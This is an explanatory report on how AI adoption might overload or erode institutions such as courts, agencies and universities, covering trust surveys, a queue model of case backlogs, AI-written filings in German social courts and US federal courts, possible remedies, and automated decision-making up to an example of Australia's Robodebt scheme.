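# AI Adoption and the Risk of Institutional Collapse: Historical Cases, Mechanisms and Evidence

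## What it means for an institution to fail

Several authors argue that wide use of artificial intelligence could leave courts, government agencies, universities, the press or whole states unable to work, or the public unwilling to rely on them. They propose different mechanisms. Some point to how easy AI makes it to write claims and applications, others to the loss of human skill, and others to governments that would no longer need their citizens' taxes or labour. Many also argue that because earlier institutions failed for similar reasons, today's may fail too. Whether that follows depends partly on what counts as failure, and the authors disagree about that.

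### Institutions and organisations

An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and shared expectations that governs a field of life, such as law or higher education. An organisation is a body that works within an institution, such as a particular court or university. In *Economic Performance through Time*, the economic historian Douglass North (1993) called institutions "the rules of the game" and organisations the players. His rules included laws, informal norms and the means of enforcing them.

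The distinction between institutions and organisations matters for any claim of collapse. A university can close without much harm to higher education, because other universities maintain the same rules and expectations. An institution can also fail while its organisations remain, which is harder to spot. For example, every court in a country can stay open and fully staffed after people have stopped treating judgments as binding.

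Unlike North, the sociologist Philip Selznick distinguished institutions from organisations by people's attachment to them. *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands* (Besharov and Khurana, 2012) explains that he saw a bare organisation as an expendable tool, which becomes an institution as its members and the surrounding community come to value it "beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand". His test, according to AcaWiki's summary of his 1957 book, *Leadership in administration*, was whether people would discard the structure once it became less efficient. Such attachment can carry an organisation through a bad decade, but it can also preserve one long after it has stopped doing anything useful, so survival alone is weak evidence of health.

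### Capacity and legitimacy

An institution's capacity is the staff, money, knowledge and procedures it can use to do its job. Procedures are the easiest to overlook. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department that tried out a fraud-detection model. The model flagged fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that these firms did not exist. The department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for tracking the flags and following them up.

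Legitimacy is the belief that an institution is entitled to be obeyed or relied on, even by those it decides against. Winners seldom object to a court, so the test of its legitimacy is whether losers comply with its rulings.

An institution can lose capacity or legitimacy without losing the other. In Greece, the share of people with high or moderately high trust in the civil service fell from 31% in 2023 to 24% in 2025, according to the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026). But over the same two years, satisfaction with the speed of service and the competence of staff rose by four percentage points among people who had recently used administrative services, and digital services had helped to cut the time it took to issue a new pension. The reverse happened in England and Wales, where jury trials stopped for about two months in spring 2020 and the queue of criminal cases was still far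 above its pre-pandemic size three years later. Yet in 2023, 62% of people in the United Kingdom trusted the courts, compared with 29% who trusted the national government. By 2025, trust in the courts had fallen to 55%, so lost capacity may reduce legitimacy after a delay, though the survey data cannot establish why trust fell.

*The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (2026) reproduces this separation in a simulation of science funding in which AI helps to review proposals. Adding AI capacity steadily reduced congestion. But at the same level of AI deployment, legitimacy survived in some runs and collapsed in others, depending on whether acceptance repaired it faster than rejection, litigation and resistance from scientists wore it down. Because a simulation's results depend on the assumptions built into it, this illustrates how legitimacy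 could collapse while congestion falls, but is not evidence that this happens in practice.

### Decline, collapse, replacement and capture

Decline is a lasting loss of capacity or legitimacy in an institution that still functions. Collapse is a rapid loss after which the institution no longer performs its main function. The share of Greeks who tended to trust their national government fell from more than half in 2004 to 7% in 2012, at the bottom of the country's economic depression. Under these definitions, this was a very steep decline but not a collapse, because the government went on passing budgets and paying pensions.

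Sometimes an institution collapses and a successor takes over its function. The Iranian monarchy fell in 1979, but the state grew stronger. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), which uses language models to score the power of states and societies through history, describes Iran as moving after 1979 towards a state that dominates society. Anyone asking whether "the institution" failed has to say which institution they mean, and whether its function was lost or only the body that performed it.

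Capture is another kind of failure, in which an institution keeps its capacity, and perhaps its good name, but stops serving the public. Selznick's own case was the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public corporation that the United States Congress chartered in 1933 to develop a poor river basin. The authority ran its farm programme through local agencies. As Besharov and Khurana recount, this won it powerful allies and let it survive long enough to build up its electricity business. The arrangement also led it to defend a relatively prosperous group of farmers and to oppose conservation policies that it was originally meant to promote. No backlog or budget figure would have revealed this. North held that those with bargaining power write the formal rules to suit themselves, so to call an institution captured one has to show that it once served a wider public than it does now.

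### What writers on AI mean by collapse

Much of the writing on AI and the state uses an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, that free societies exist in a "narrow corridor" where state and society keep each other in check. Bullock and colleagues think artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks, could push countries out of the corridor in either direction, towards a "despotic Leviathan" that watches and controls everyone or an "absent Leviathan" that has lost its authority to private actors with their own AI. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor* gives China after 1949 as a historical example of the despotic kind and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as an example of the absent kind.

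Authors tend to worry about different kinds of institutional failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) describes a future in which slow governments break up or shrink to a few core tasks while private companies provide the rest, including security. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) have nearly the opposite worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*, that states will keep functioning, and may control more than before, but will have little reason to answer to people whose work they no longer need. Carvalho (2025) describes a broader "tail risk" in which AI concentrates the global economy, breaks democratic institutions and tears the social fabric until human productivity itself collapses. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) are concerned with the destruction from within of civic institutions such as the rule of law and the free press. Theories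 of how entire societies collapse address a still larger scale.

In the terms set out above, a state too weak to act has suffered a collapse of capacity, usually followed by a loss of legitimacy. A state too strong to be held accountable is closer to capture, since its capacity may be higher than ever. The same evidence can therefore ease one fear and worsen the other. If an AI system let a tax agency clear its backlog and catch every evader, that would count against the fear of an absent state, but it would not reassure someone who fears a despotic one and might well worry them more.

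### How researchers measure failure

Trust surveys are the most common yardstick. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, asks people to rate their trust in an institution from 0 to 10 and counts answers of 6 or more as high or moderately high. This is the nearest thing to a regular measure of legitimacy, but trust is not quite the same as legitimacy. The OECD defines trust as a belief that an institution will meet one's expectations of positive behaviour, and a taxpayer may expect nothing good from the government yet still think they owe the tax. The OECD also warns against treating every low score as a failure, because citizens of a democracy should be somewhat sceptical of politicians.

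The scores also have weaknesses as measurements. In most countries, the OECD survey uses online panels filled by quota instead of random samples. News events and question wording also affect the answers. The pandemic seems to have raised trust in many countries in 2020 and 2021, which makes the next survey wave look like a decline. Trust in Japan's national government rose by 22 percentage points between 2021 and 2025, but the OECD changed the Japanese term for "national government" during that period, after many people gave a neutral answer or none.

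Backlogs and processing times measure capacity more closely, because they record what an office did instead of what people think of it. But a queue grows when more people apply as well as when staff leave, so its length alone does not distinguish an overloaded office from a depleted one. Queues can also shrink for bad reasons, as when officials read less of each file or refuse more applications, or when applicants give up. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that an institution can become irrelevant to the people it serves while its visible activity continues as normal. The paper suggests tracking how often those people dissent from decisions and how many choose a human-only service when they have the option. Both measures are sensible, although the second would also count people who would avoid any unfamiliar machine, however well it worked.

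Compliance means, for instance, the share of taxes that people pay or of court orders that they obey. Because it is behaviour, it is harder to fake than an opinion. But people comply out of fear as well as belief, so compliance may be high under a government that rules by fear. An agency can also count only the violations it finds, so recorded compliance may improve if it loses half its inspectors.

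Regime survival is the crudest measure of institutional failure because it misses any failure until the regime falls. It can also make a weak state look more successful than a strong one. Iran's regime fell in 1979, but a powerful state followed. Mobutu Sese Seko's regime in Congo lasted about three decades, although for much of that time the state could do little for anyone.

Each of these can change without the others, so a claim that an institution is failing is much stronger when two of them support it. For example, processing times might rise, and trust might then fall among the people who had to wait.

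### Trust before and after generative AI

ChatGPT brought generative AI to the general public in November 2022. By then, trust in some institutions had been falling for decades, while trust in others had been rising. Political scientists have pooled 3,377 survey results, covering about 5.3 million respondents in 143 countries between 1958 and 2019, and estimated a separate trend for each institution. The first column of figures below gives their estimate for democracies worldwide. The other two cover the 29 countries that the OECD surveyed in both 2023 and 2025, and give the share of people with high or moderately high trust in each institution.

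| Institution | Change in trust, 1990–2019 | OECD, 2023 | OECD, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National parliament | down 8.4 points | 37% | 37% |
| National government | down 7.3 points | 40% | 41% |
| Political parties | down, but not clearly on every method | 25% | 27% |
| Courts and legal system | no clear overall trend | 54% | 55% |
| Civil service | up 5.2 points | 46% | 46% |
| Police | up 12.5 points | 63% | 63% |

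The size of the estimated changes depends on the method. A different algorithm also shows a fall in trust in parliaments, but puts it at 18 points, from 52.5% to 34.5%. Trust in parliament declined in about 36 democracies and rose in six (Denmark, Ecuador, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland), while in most countries it fluctuated without a trend. Many of the declines steepened around the financial crisis of 2008. In Latin America, trust rose until the early 2010s and then dropped sharply.

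The long decline in trust has been in elected bodies, while trust in the courts, civil service and police has mostly held steady or risen. Several of the proposed mechanisms by which AI could damage institutions involve this second group, which applies the rules. A marked fall in trust in the civil service or the police would break with the past trend and need explaining, whereas a further fall in trust in parliament would continue an old trend and prove very little about AI.

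The OECD averages had shown no such break by late 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release. The United States did not take part in the OECD survey, but the Partnership for Public Service asked Americans the same question in spring 2026. Its *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports that only 27% trusted the federal government, slightly fewer than a year before. But American trust had already reached historic lows in the years after 2016.

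Nobody can attribute a recent fall in trust to AI without a comparison. Between 2023 and 2025, trust in the national government fell from 34% to 22% in France and rose from 37% to 51% in South Korea, although people in both countries had the same chatbots. France had gone through a string of short-lived governments, while South Korea had removed a president and elected another, and these events look like much likelier causes. The stable average does not rule out harm from AI either, since a recovery from the pandemic and from inflation could have offset it. A useful test would compare, before and after the tools arrived, the same service in places that adopted AI early and late, or the types of claim that AI can write and the types it cannot.

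### Four questions for every mechanism

The arguments about AI and institutions mix history, theory and early data, often in the same paragraph. Four questions keep them apart.

1. Did the historical case happen as told? Cases lose detail as authors pass them on, and occasionally they lose the order of events. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor* has Congolese state power rising under Mobutu and then collapsing around independence in 1960, but Mobutu took power in 1965.

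2. Does AI reproduce the cause? A similar outcome is not enough. A court that stopped hearing cases because the ministry cut its budget is a poor precedent for a court that AI-written claims might overwhelm, even if the queues outside look the same.

3. Has anyone observed the effect? *AI and Leviathan* sets out its future in dated stages up to the 2040s, and Carvalho offers an explicit tail risk. Such scenarios can turn out to be right, and some harms would arrive too late to prevent if everyone waited for data. They remain predictions, and an elaborate one is no better supported than a plain one.

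4. Did the institution recover? If institutions of a certain kind usually bounce back, the precedent supports a warning about disruption and not about collapse. Recovery can be slow, though. Trust in the Greek government rose again after 2012, but even at its best moments, in 2015 and 2020, it did not exceed 37%, against an average of 44% before 2008. *AI Debris* (2026) predicts something similar for organisations that install an AI system, watch it fail and remove it: the damage to their credibility outlasts the machine, and people meet the next reform with more suspicion. The note offers a classification rather than measurements, so how long such damage lasts is still an open question.

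## Overload when claims and applications become cheap to write

Most people with a grievance never file a claim, and many who qualify for a benefit never apply for it. One reason is friction: the time, money, skill or trouble it takes to file or apply. Courts and agencies have come to depend on this friction because few could process everything people have a right to send. AI tools can now draft a legally coherent complaint in minutes, so several authors expect public services to receive far more submissions than they can handle.

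### Why a small surge can cause long delays

In the simplest model, a person files a claim when the chance of success multiplied by the benefit exceeds the cost of filing. A €500 claim with a 20% chance of success is worth €100 on average, so nobody would file it if the time and advice cost €150. If an AI tool cuts that cost to €10, filing becomes worthwhile for everyone in the same position.

People do not really work this out in euros, and stigma or habit keeps many from claiming money they are sure to get. Across a population, though, easier filing tends to bring in more requests. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) gives the example of Boston, where residents' reports to the city rose by 33% after it introduced an app for requesting municipal services.

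The cost and effort of filing have always deterred claims based on their size as well as their merit. If filing costs €150, someone certain to win €120 won't file, while someone with a 5% chance of winning €10,000 will. When the cost falls to €10, the new claims will therefore include good small ones as well as weak ones.

The office must still process every case that arrives. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random and one office deals with them in turn. The average time that a case spends in the system is then:

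1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If an office can decide 100 cases a week and receives 90, the average case takes a tenth of a week from arrival to decision. If arrivals rise by 10%, to 99, the average time rises tenfold, to a full week. Above 100 arrivals a week, there is no stable average because the backlog keeps growing. At 105, it grows by about 260 cases a year.

Longer filings slow the office down much as extra filings do. If the office still receives 90 cases a week but each takes 10% longer to decide, its capacity falls to about 91 a week, and the average time rises to 1.1 weeks.

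Real offices have more options than the model allows, since they can hire, work overtime or reject hopeless cases quickly. The model mainly explains why an office can cope for years and then deteriorate within months. In *AI and Leviathan*, Samuel Hammond forecasts overwhelmed courts because he expects governments to adjust too slowly.

### The Court of Chancery

The English Court of Chancery is the classic example of a court that could not keep up with its cases. It heard disputes over trusts, wills and property under equity, a set of principles that had developed to soften the strict common law. Until 1813 only two judges heard its cases, the Master of the Rolls and the Lord Chancellor, and the Lord Chancellor also sat in the cabinet and presided over the House of Lords. The court took its evidence in writing, and many of its officials lived on fees that the parties paid for each step and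 each copy, so they earned more from slow cases.

Suits in Chancery could outlast the people who began them. People had complained about this since at least 1653, when one of the short-lived parliaments of the English republic voted to abolish the court, without effect. By the time Charles Dickens published *Bleak House* in 1852–53, Chancery was notorious for ruinous delay. The novel's central lawsuit ends only when legal costs have consumed the whole estate.

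By then Parliament had begun to add judges. It created one vice-chancellor in 1813, two more in 1841 and new appeal judges in 1851. Acts of 1852 simplified Chancery procedure, replaced many fees with salaries, and abolished the office of master, whose holders had been a major source of delay. The Judicature Acts of 1873 and 1875 merged Chancery and the common-law courts into a single system, whose High Court still has a Chancery Division.

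Chancery therefore lost legitimacy over a long period and was then successfully reformed, but it did not collapse. It never stopped deciding cases, and the 1873 Act strengthened its body of law by providing that equity would generally prevail where it conflicted with the common law. But the reform came roughly two centuries after the vote to abolish the court, and the families whose estates had been spent on legal costs got nothing back.

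The Chancery backlog is only a partial precedent for AI. The similarity is that the court had a fixed number of judges and a procedure that nobody inside it had much reason to shorten. But starting a Chancery suit was notoriously expensive, so cheap claims did not cause the backlog.

### Agentic flooding

Schmitz and colleagues made the first broad attempt to find out whether AI is already overloading public services. They use the term "agentic flooding" for a surge in the number or complexity of requests that puts a service under substantial strain and happens because AI tools make requests easier to make. Their "agents" include ordinary chatbots that can search the web.

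They used language models to search 12 countries and 13 areas of government, which produced 2,288 services to investigate. A case entered the dataset only if it met three conditions:

1. There was a plausible and specific way for AI to make requests to that service cheaper.
2. An official statement or action, or another good source, showed that demand had changed in a matching way. Rising volumes alone did not count.
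3. The government, or a reputable outside source such as an established newspaper, had publicly linked the change to AI.

A human check left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions, fewer than one in twenty of the candidates. They range from freedom of information requests in Australia to objections to property valuations in the Netherlands. In Brazil, people had used AI to fake medical certificates for disability benefit. Fifty cases (60%) involved more requests, 76 (90%) involved more complex ones, and 42 involved both. In 87% of the cases, a chatbot had made sophisticated legal text easy to produce. People almost always handled the rest of the process themselves, and the researchers found no sign yet of software that files claims on its own.

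The researchers warn that these data support neither causal claims nor estimates of how common flooding is. Only 25 of the cases have figures over time, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT. The definition requires that AI caused the surge, but a case could be included if a credible source said it had. In 58 cases that source was a government official. Schmitz and colleagues reply that any other explanation would have to account for independent mistakes across many countries and services. This is a reasonable argument, but the mistakes might not be independent. Officials in different countries read the same news about AI, and an agency with a backlog has reason to blame an outside cause rather than its own errors.

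The high share of complex requests also needs cautious interpretation, because AI use is easier to recognize in a rambling 40-page letter with invented citations than in a short form. Officials may therefore be missing much of the overload that comes from the number of requests alone.

The researchers judge the damage so far to be moderate. In the worst-hit services, such as civil courts and tax objections, each request could bring the applicant real money or force the authority to do legally required work, and little except the difficulty of applying had limited the number of requests.

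### The German social courts

One of the most serious cases in the dataset is Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance. Claimants pay no court fees and need no lawyer, so writing the claim was most of the work. Schmitz and colleagues report that some of these courts attributed a 55% rise in cases in 2025 largely to AI, and that some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In an August 2026 interview with Rath (2026), published in *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, the president of the Federal Social Court warned that AI-written urgent applications could block the justice system.

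Official statistics show smaller increases for whole states. *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (Justiz NRW, 2026) reports that new social court suits in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, rose by 9.3% in 2025, to 66,308. That was still far below the 89,384 filed in 2018. *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (Hessisches Landessozialgericht, 2026) reports that new cases in Hesse rose by 19% in 2025 and were 46% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

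The Hessian judges say that AI has made filings much longer, and that these filings often describe events that did not happen and cite rulings incorrectly. Judges still have to read them in full. When a court asks a question, it may receive another long AI-written text with new errors. Some claimants trust a chatbot over the court on questions of law.

The judges are more cautious about attributing the number of cases to AI, and also cite a weak economy, higher living costs and welfare reforms. The breakdown by type of claim supports their caution. Between 2024 and 2025, cases about basic income support for jobseekers rose by 42%, while accident insurance cases did not rise, although both groups had access to the same chatbots. AI may help less with accident claims, which tend to depend on medical evidence, but the pattern suggests that something also changed in the benefits system.

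Sell (2026), in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut*, reports similar evidence from welfare and lawyers' groups. Urgent court cases against job centres, the offices that pay this support, rose by 125% from January to July 2026 compared with the year before. The groups blame harsher decisions by the job centres. They have an interest in saying so, but about a third of the lawsuits that ended in 2025 led to at least a partial correction, so many of those claims were sound.

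Courts cannot count AI-written filings because people do not label them as such. Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) says that its estimates of AI use are based on the experience of the court's judges. When members of parliament asked about AI-written filings in other branches of the courts, the federal government replied in a document published by the Bundestag that it had no concrete findings on a current increase.

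The courts have not yet broken down. Hesse's social courts received 20,330 cases in 2025 and closed 19,851, so their backlog grew by about 2%. An ordinary suit took 20.7 months, up from 20, while urgent cases got slightly faster. The Duisburg social court's *Pressebericht 2025* attributes a jump in urgent cases largely to AI, but it also reports that the average case length fell from 14.8 to 13.65 months.

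These courts have also recovered from a recent surge. In 2018 a wave of billing disputes between hospitals and health insurers more than doubled Hesse's health insurance cases in one year. The backlog peaked at 36,108 cases in 2019 and took until 2024 to fall to 25,769. The present surge may be harder to absorb. If cases kept arriving at the pace of early 2026 and the courts closed no more than in 2025, the backlog would grow by about 4,700 cases a year. The earlier wave eventually ended because hospitals and insurers had no more old bills to dispute, but the present one has no obvious end.

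### Self-represented litigants in US federal courts

The most detailed evidence comes from the United States, where people may bring a federal civil case without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding those brought by prisoners. For most of that period, about 11% of cases had a self-represented party. The share rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025, when there were 41,490 such cases, up from an earlier average of 23,210 a year.

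Several details fit the theory that AI made filing easier. The growth came from plaintiffs, who choose to go to court, while the number of self-represented defendants fell. Civil rights claims and other cases that start with a fairly standard written complaint rose sharply, but patent and securities cases hardly changed. In all but six states, the 2025 figure was higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022, so no local policy can explain the growth.

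Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample over-represents cases with lawyers, so the results show that AI text is spreading through the courts but not how much of it comes from people without lawyers. A second study, *Artificial Access to Justice* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), used about 2.8 million filings and found an almost identical rise in the share of self-represented plaintiffs, from 11.3% to 16.9%. The rise remained after adjustment for earlier trends and other factors.

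Neither study had a comparison group, because everyone got the tools at once. Shah and Levy say that their paper is descriptive and does not identify a causal effect. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that they still give AI too much weight as an explanation. It points to rising household debt, and to federal agencies that largely stopped bringing consumer and civil rights cases in 2025, which left people to sue for themselves. It also notes that self-represented filings rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, long before chatbots. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* gives a rise of almost 13% between 2007 and 2013, so the size of the earlier rise depends on the years and data chosen.

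Debt is a weak explanation for this pattern, because people who fall behind on their debts mostly get sued, which would have increased the number of self-represented defendants. The retreat of the federal agencies may well explain part of the jump in 2025, but the share had already risen by about three percentage points in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024. Georgetown Law also objects that AI detectors make mistakes and that nobody had tested this one on legal writing. But the 800 older complaints were, in effect, such a test, and the detector passed. AI probably accounts for a substantial part of the rise, though nobody can yet say how much.

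The effect of this rise on the courts is less clear. By spring 2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. A docket entry is a filing, order or other recorded event, and each takes up some of the court's time. Most of the growth came from an increase in the number of cases, but entries per self-represented case also rose by 38%, compared with 23% in cases where both sides had lawyers. Even so, about the same proportion of self-represented cases finished within 180 days as before the pandemic.

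Outcomes also changed little. Judges dismissed 63% of the self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, compared with 60% before, while settlements rose from 20% to 23% and losses fell from 19% to 13%. If AI had mainly brought in hopeless claims, dismissals and losses together should have risen, but they fell slightly. These figures exclude cases that took longer, which may have had different outcomes.

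Congress fixes the number of federal judges, so the courts must have had some spare capacity or spent less time on each case. The second possibility is more worrying, and the data cannot rule it out.

### Effort as a signal

The effort of applying kept numbers down, but it also provided information about applicants. A letter written for a particular job showed that the applicant could write and cared enough to make the effort. Such a signal works only while it is harder to produce for people who lack the quality in question. Once a chatbot can give everyone a well-tailored letter with no effort, the letter no longer separates strong applicants from weak ones. Hiring more staff can shorten a queue, but it cannot restore this information.

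The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has collected 50 kinds of interaction that AI has made easier, from grant proposals to insurance claims. The strongest evidence in his *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* that AI can make applications less informative is a 2025 study by Cui, Dias and Ye of 5 million cover letters on Freelancer.com, a website where freelancers bid for jobs. Using AI raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 51%, but the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the applicant got a callback fell by 51%. Employers relied more on applicants' past work. Hiring carried on, but newcomers with no past work to show were at a disadvantage. Ordinary employers may find it harder to replace the letter, because freelance jobs are short and the website displays each person's record.

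In peer review, where researchers judge each other's papers before publication, AI makes both papers and reviews weaker evidence of the work behind them. The machine-learning conference ICLR received about 11,600 papers for its 2025 meeting and about 19,500 for 2026, although much of that growth reflects the boom in the field. Pangram Labs, the company whose detector Shah and Levy used, scanned the reviews for the 2026 meeting and classed 21% as entirely AI-written, compared with about 1% of the papers. A detailed review used to be decent evidence that someone had read the paper. Editors who can no longer assume this have to check the reviewers as well as the authors, which takes more of experts' already scarce time.

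In an early case of this overload, the literary magazine *Clarkesworld* received about five times its usual number of stories in February 2023, as Shah and Levy recount, and temporarily closed to submissions. Courts can't respond this way because they have to hear the cases that people bring.

Freedman (2026) observes in *Drowning in slop* that most British universities had moved towards coursework just before chatbots made it easy to cheat. In a survey that the Higher Education Policy Institute published in early 2025, 88% of British undergraduates said they had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. Many used it only to explain ideas or summarise articles, which need not be cheating, but teachers can no longer reliably tell such use from cheating. In an experiment at the University of Reading, Peter Scarfe and colleagues submitted AI-written exam answers under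 the names of 33 invented students. Markers failed to spot 94% of the submissions and on average gave them higher grades than real students' work.

Employers can judge a graduate's abilities from a degree only if the graduate did the work, so cheating affects the legitimacy of universities as well as their workload. Supervised exams and oral questioning can make degrees reliable evidence of ability again, but they take more staff time and are less convenient. The accountancy body ACCA decided to end most of its remote exams from March 2026 because it could no longer keep up with cheating. An essay published by O'Reilly argues that societies have usually responded in this way, by creating new gatekeepers when credibility becomes easy to fake. That is reassuring about the long run, but employers may have less trust in the degrees of students who graduate in the meantime.

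### Whether the remedies work

Governments had responded explicitly in just over half of the 84 flooding cases, mostly in small ways. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, made submitting harder in 14 and made minor changes to the service in 13. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to stop most flooding and consider an acute operational collapse unlikely. They base this view on earlier surges, such as mass comment campaigns, because they did not measure whether the new responses worked.

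**Fees.** Fees are quick to introduce and certain to reduce demand. In November 2026 the justice ministers of the German states agreed to examine a personal contribution for AI-written urgent applications to the social courts (Schebitz 2026, *Justizministerkonferenz 2026*). To charge only for AI-written applications, the courts would need a way to recognise them, which they do not have. A charge on all applications would affect people who are suing because they have too little to live on. The Hessian court responds that other German courts charge fees and give legal aid to those who cannot pay. But most people who sue a job centre would qualify for that aid, and a judge would have to assess each request, so the saving might be small.

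Britain has already tried charging workers to bring claims against their employers in its employment tribunals. From 2013 they had to pay up to £1,200, and the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. The proportion that succeeded did not rise, so the fees had kept out good claims along with bad ones. The Supreme Court struck down the fees in 2017 because they prevented access to justice. Freedman reports that claims to the tribunals rose by 39% in the year to March 2026 and that the tribunals are scheduling some hearings for 2029.

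A fee refunded to successful claimants would better sort claims by merit. If the fee is €100, a person with a 20% chance of winning loses €80 on average, while a person with a 90% chance loses only €10. But even someone with an excellent case needs €100 to spare when they file.

**Identity checks and rate limits.** Identity checks stop one person from filing under many names and make it possible to limit how much each person sends. They don't reduce the load when many real people file one claim each, and without a limit they may not stop even one determined sender. Beck-aktuell's *Mein Justizpostfach* (2026) reports that one man sent more than 180,000 pages through Germany's secure online mailbox for the courts, which requires users to prove their identity, before Berlin's administrative court stopped it. Longer requests are even more common than extra ones, so a limit on pages may help more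 than a limit on claims. A page limit would also put fairly little burden on poorer users, because a chatbot can shorten a text as easily as it can pad one.

**Redesign.** A structured form that asks only for the relevant facts leaves little room for long arguments. The German judges' association NRV (2026) proposes helping people to file online in the social courts, which would keep access open and give judges clearer claims. An agency can also reduce complaints by making fewer mistakes. In Sell's figures, errors or omissions by the administration were decisive in 51% of successful objections to job centre decisions. But large redesigns often need new laws and can take years, so they help little once a surge has begun.

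**AI in processing.** In the queue model, a small gain in speed can also greatly shorten delays at an office near capacity. If an office with 99 arrivals a week and a capacity of 100 could cut the time per case by 10%, the average time a case spends there would drop from a week to less than a tenth of a week. The Hessian court wants software to register cases, summarise long filings and check citations, while judges continue to decide cases. This looks like the most promising response to longer filings because it directly reduces the time spent reading them. The risks are that officials come to rely on the summaries, or that software starts to make decisions and gets them wrong. Legal limits may also slow its use. Shah and Levy note that the body that sets policy for US federal courts has told judges not to draft opinions with AI.

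Remedies that keep access open tend to take longer to put in place than those that restrict it. Schmitz and colleagues therefore think governments may fall back on friction when a surge arrives because nothing else is ready. They recommend that agencies work out now which services are most exposed, build identity checks into those services and settle which responses would be legal. Freedman fears that a panicked government would suppress demand so harshly that it hurts the people who most need help. The usual measures of capacity would miss this harm because they leave out claims that people could not file.

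## Automated decisions for which no official answers

An overloaded court or agency can save a lot of time by letting software do part of the deciding. The person who loses may then find that no official can explain the decision or feels free to change it. Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, think this will eventually destroy the institutions that rely on AI, even where the software works as its designers intended. Governments have automated decisions for decades, so the professors' argument can be tested against public failures such as Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the British Post Office's Horizon software.

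### Hartzog and Silbey's argument

In their 2026 *UC Law Journal* article, Hartzog and Silbey start from what an institution needs to last. It needs a purpose and a hierarchy of roles that makes clear who made a decision and who can overrule it. It needs expertise that experienced people pass on to newcomers, and enough independence to use that expertise. People inside and outside the institution must also believe in its mission and competence, which is easier when it gives reasons, admits mistakes and adapts to change.

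Hartzog and Silbey then ask how AI's "affordances" affect these needs. An affordance is a property of an object that suggests how to use it. One example in their early draft is that a person can lift a coffee mug to the mouth. Similarly, a system that produces fluent, confident answers at almost no cost makes it easy to accept the answer, hand over the task and skip the conversation with a colleague. They therefore reject the view that AI is a neutral tool, and they think that even people who use it exactly as designed will weaken the institution.

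They argue that AI erodes expertise whether or not its answers are right. Right answers leave staff with less practice and less to teach their successors, while wrong answers spread unless staff spend time finding and fixing them. They add that systems trained on past data cope badly with change. This last point depends on current AI capabilities, so it may date quickly.

Hartzog and Silbey use "short-circuiting" decisions to mean removing the moments when somebody reflects on a choice or objects to it. An insurer that chooses which medical bills to pay makes a moral choice as well as a calculation. If a filter chooses instead, its developers have settled the rule in advance, and the patient learns only that the bill is higher. Hartzog and Silbey also imagine a taxpayer who gets a demand for $100,000 from a tax agency. The agency's officials do not know how the system reached that figure,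 but assume that it is unbiased and correct. The taxpayer can hold nobody to account and cannot predict whether the system would treat a neighbour the same way.

Software also has no conscience and no career to risk. The authors recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and disobeyed orders by not passing it on. They argue that an institution that replaces such people with machines loses the dissent that would have corrected its mistakes.

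Their claim that AI isolates people has weaker support. They argue that employees who turn to a chatbot have less contact with each other and so lose the habit of handling disagreement. They cite a survey of people who had received sloppy AI-written work from a colleague, half of whom then thought the colleague less capable. But careless work presumably damaged reputations before AI too, so the survey is weak evidence about solidarity.

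Hartzog and Silbey conclude that the more AI an institution uses, the more rigid and less legitimate it becomes, until it cannot survive. They do not say how much AI is too much or how long this takes, so it is hard to know what evidence would count against their claim. One of their main examples is the Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump set up in 2025 to cut the US federal government. It used AI to monitor employees and combine data that agencies had deliberately kept apart. But its leaders had set out to shrink those agencies, and would probably have done a lot of damage even without AI.

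### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held only an annual figure. The Department of Human Services compared the two automatically. If they did not match and the recipient could not explain why, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

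To see how this "income averaging" created false debts, suppose someone has no income for 13 fortnights on benefit, then finds a job and earns A$2,000 in each of the next 13. Their annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. For simplicity, assume the full benefit is A$600 and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200.

| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13, on benefit | Fortnights 14–26, in work |
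|---|---|---|
| Real income | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | A$600 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on real income | A$600 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | A$200 | None claimed |
| Alleged overpayment | A$400 | A$0 |

The system would demand 13 times A$400, or A$5,200, from a person who had reported everything correctly and owed nothing.

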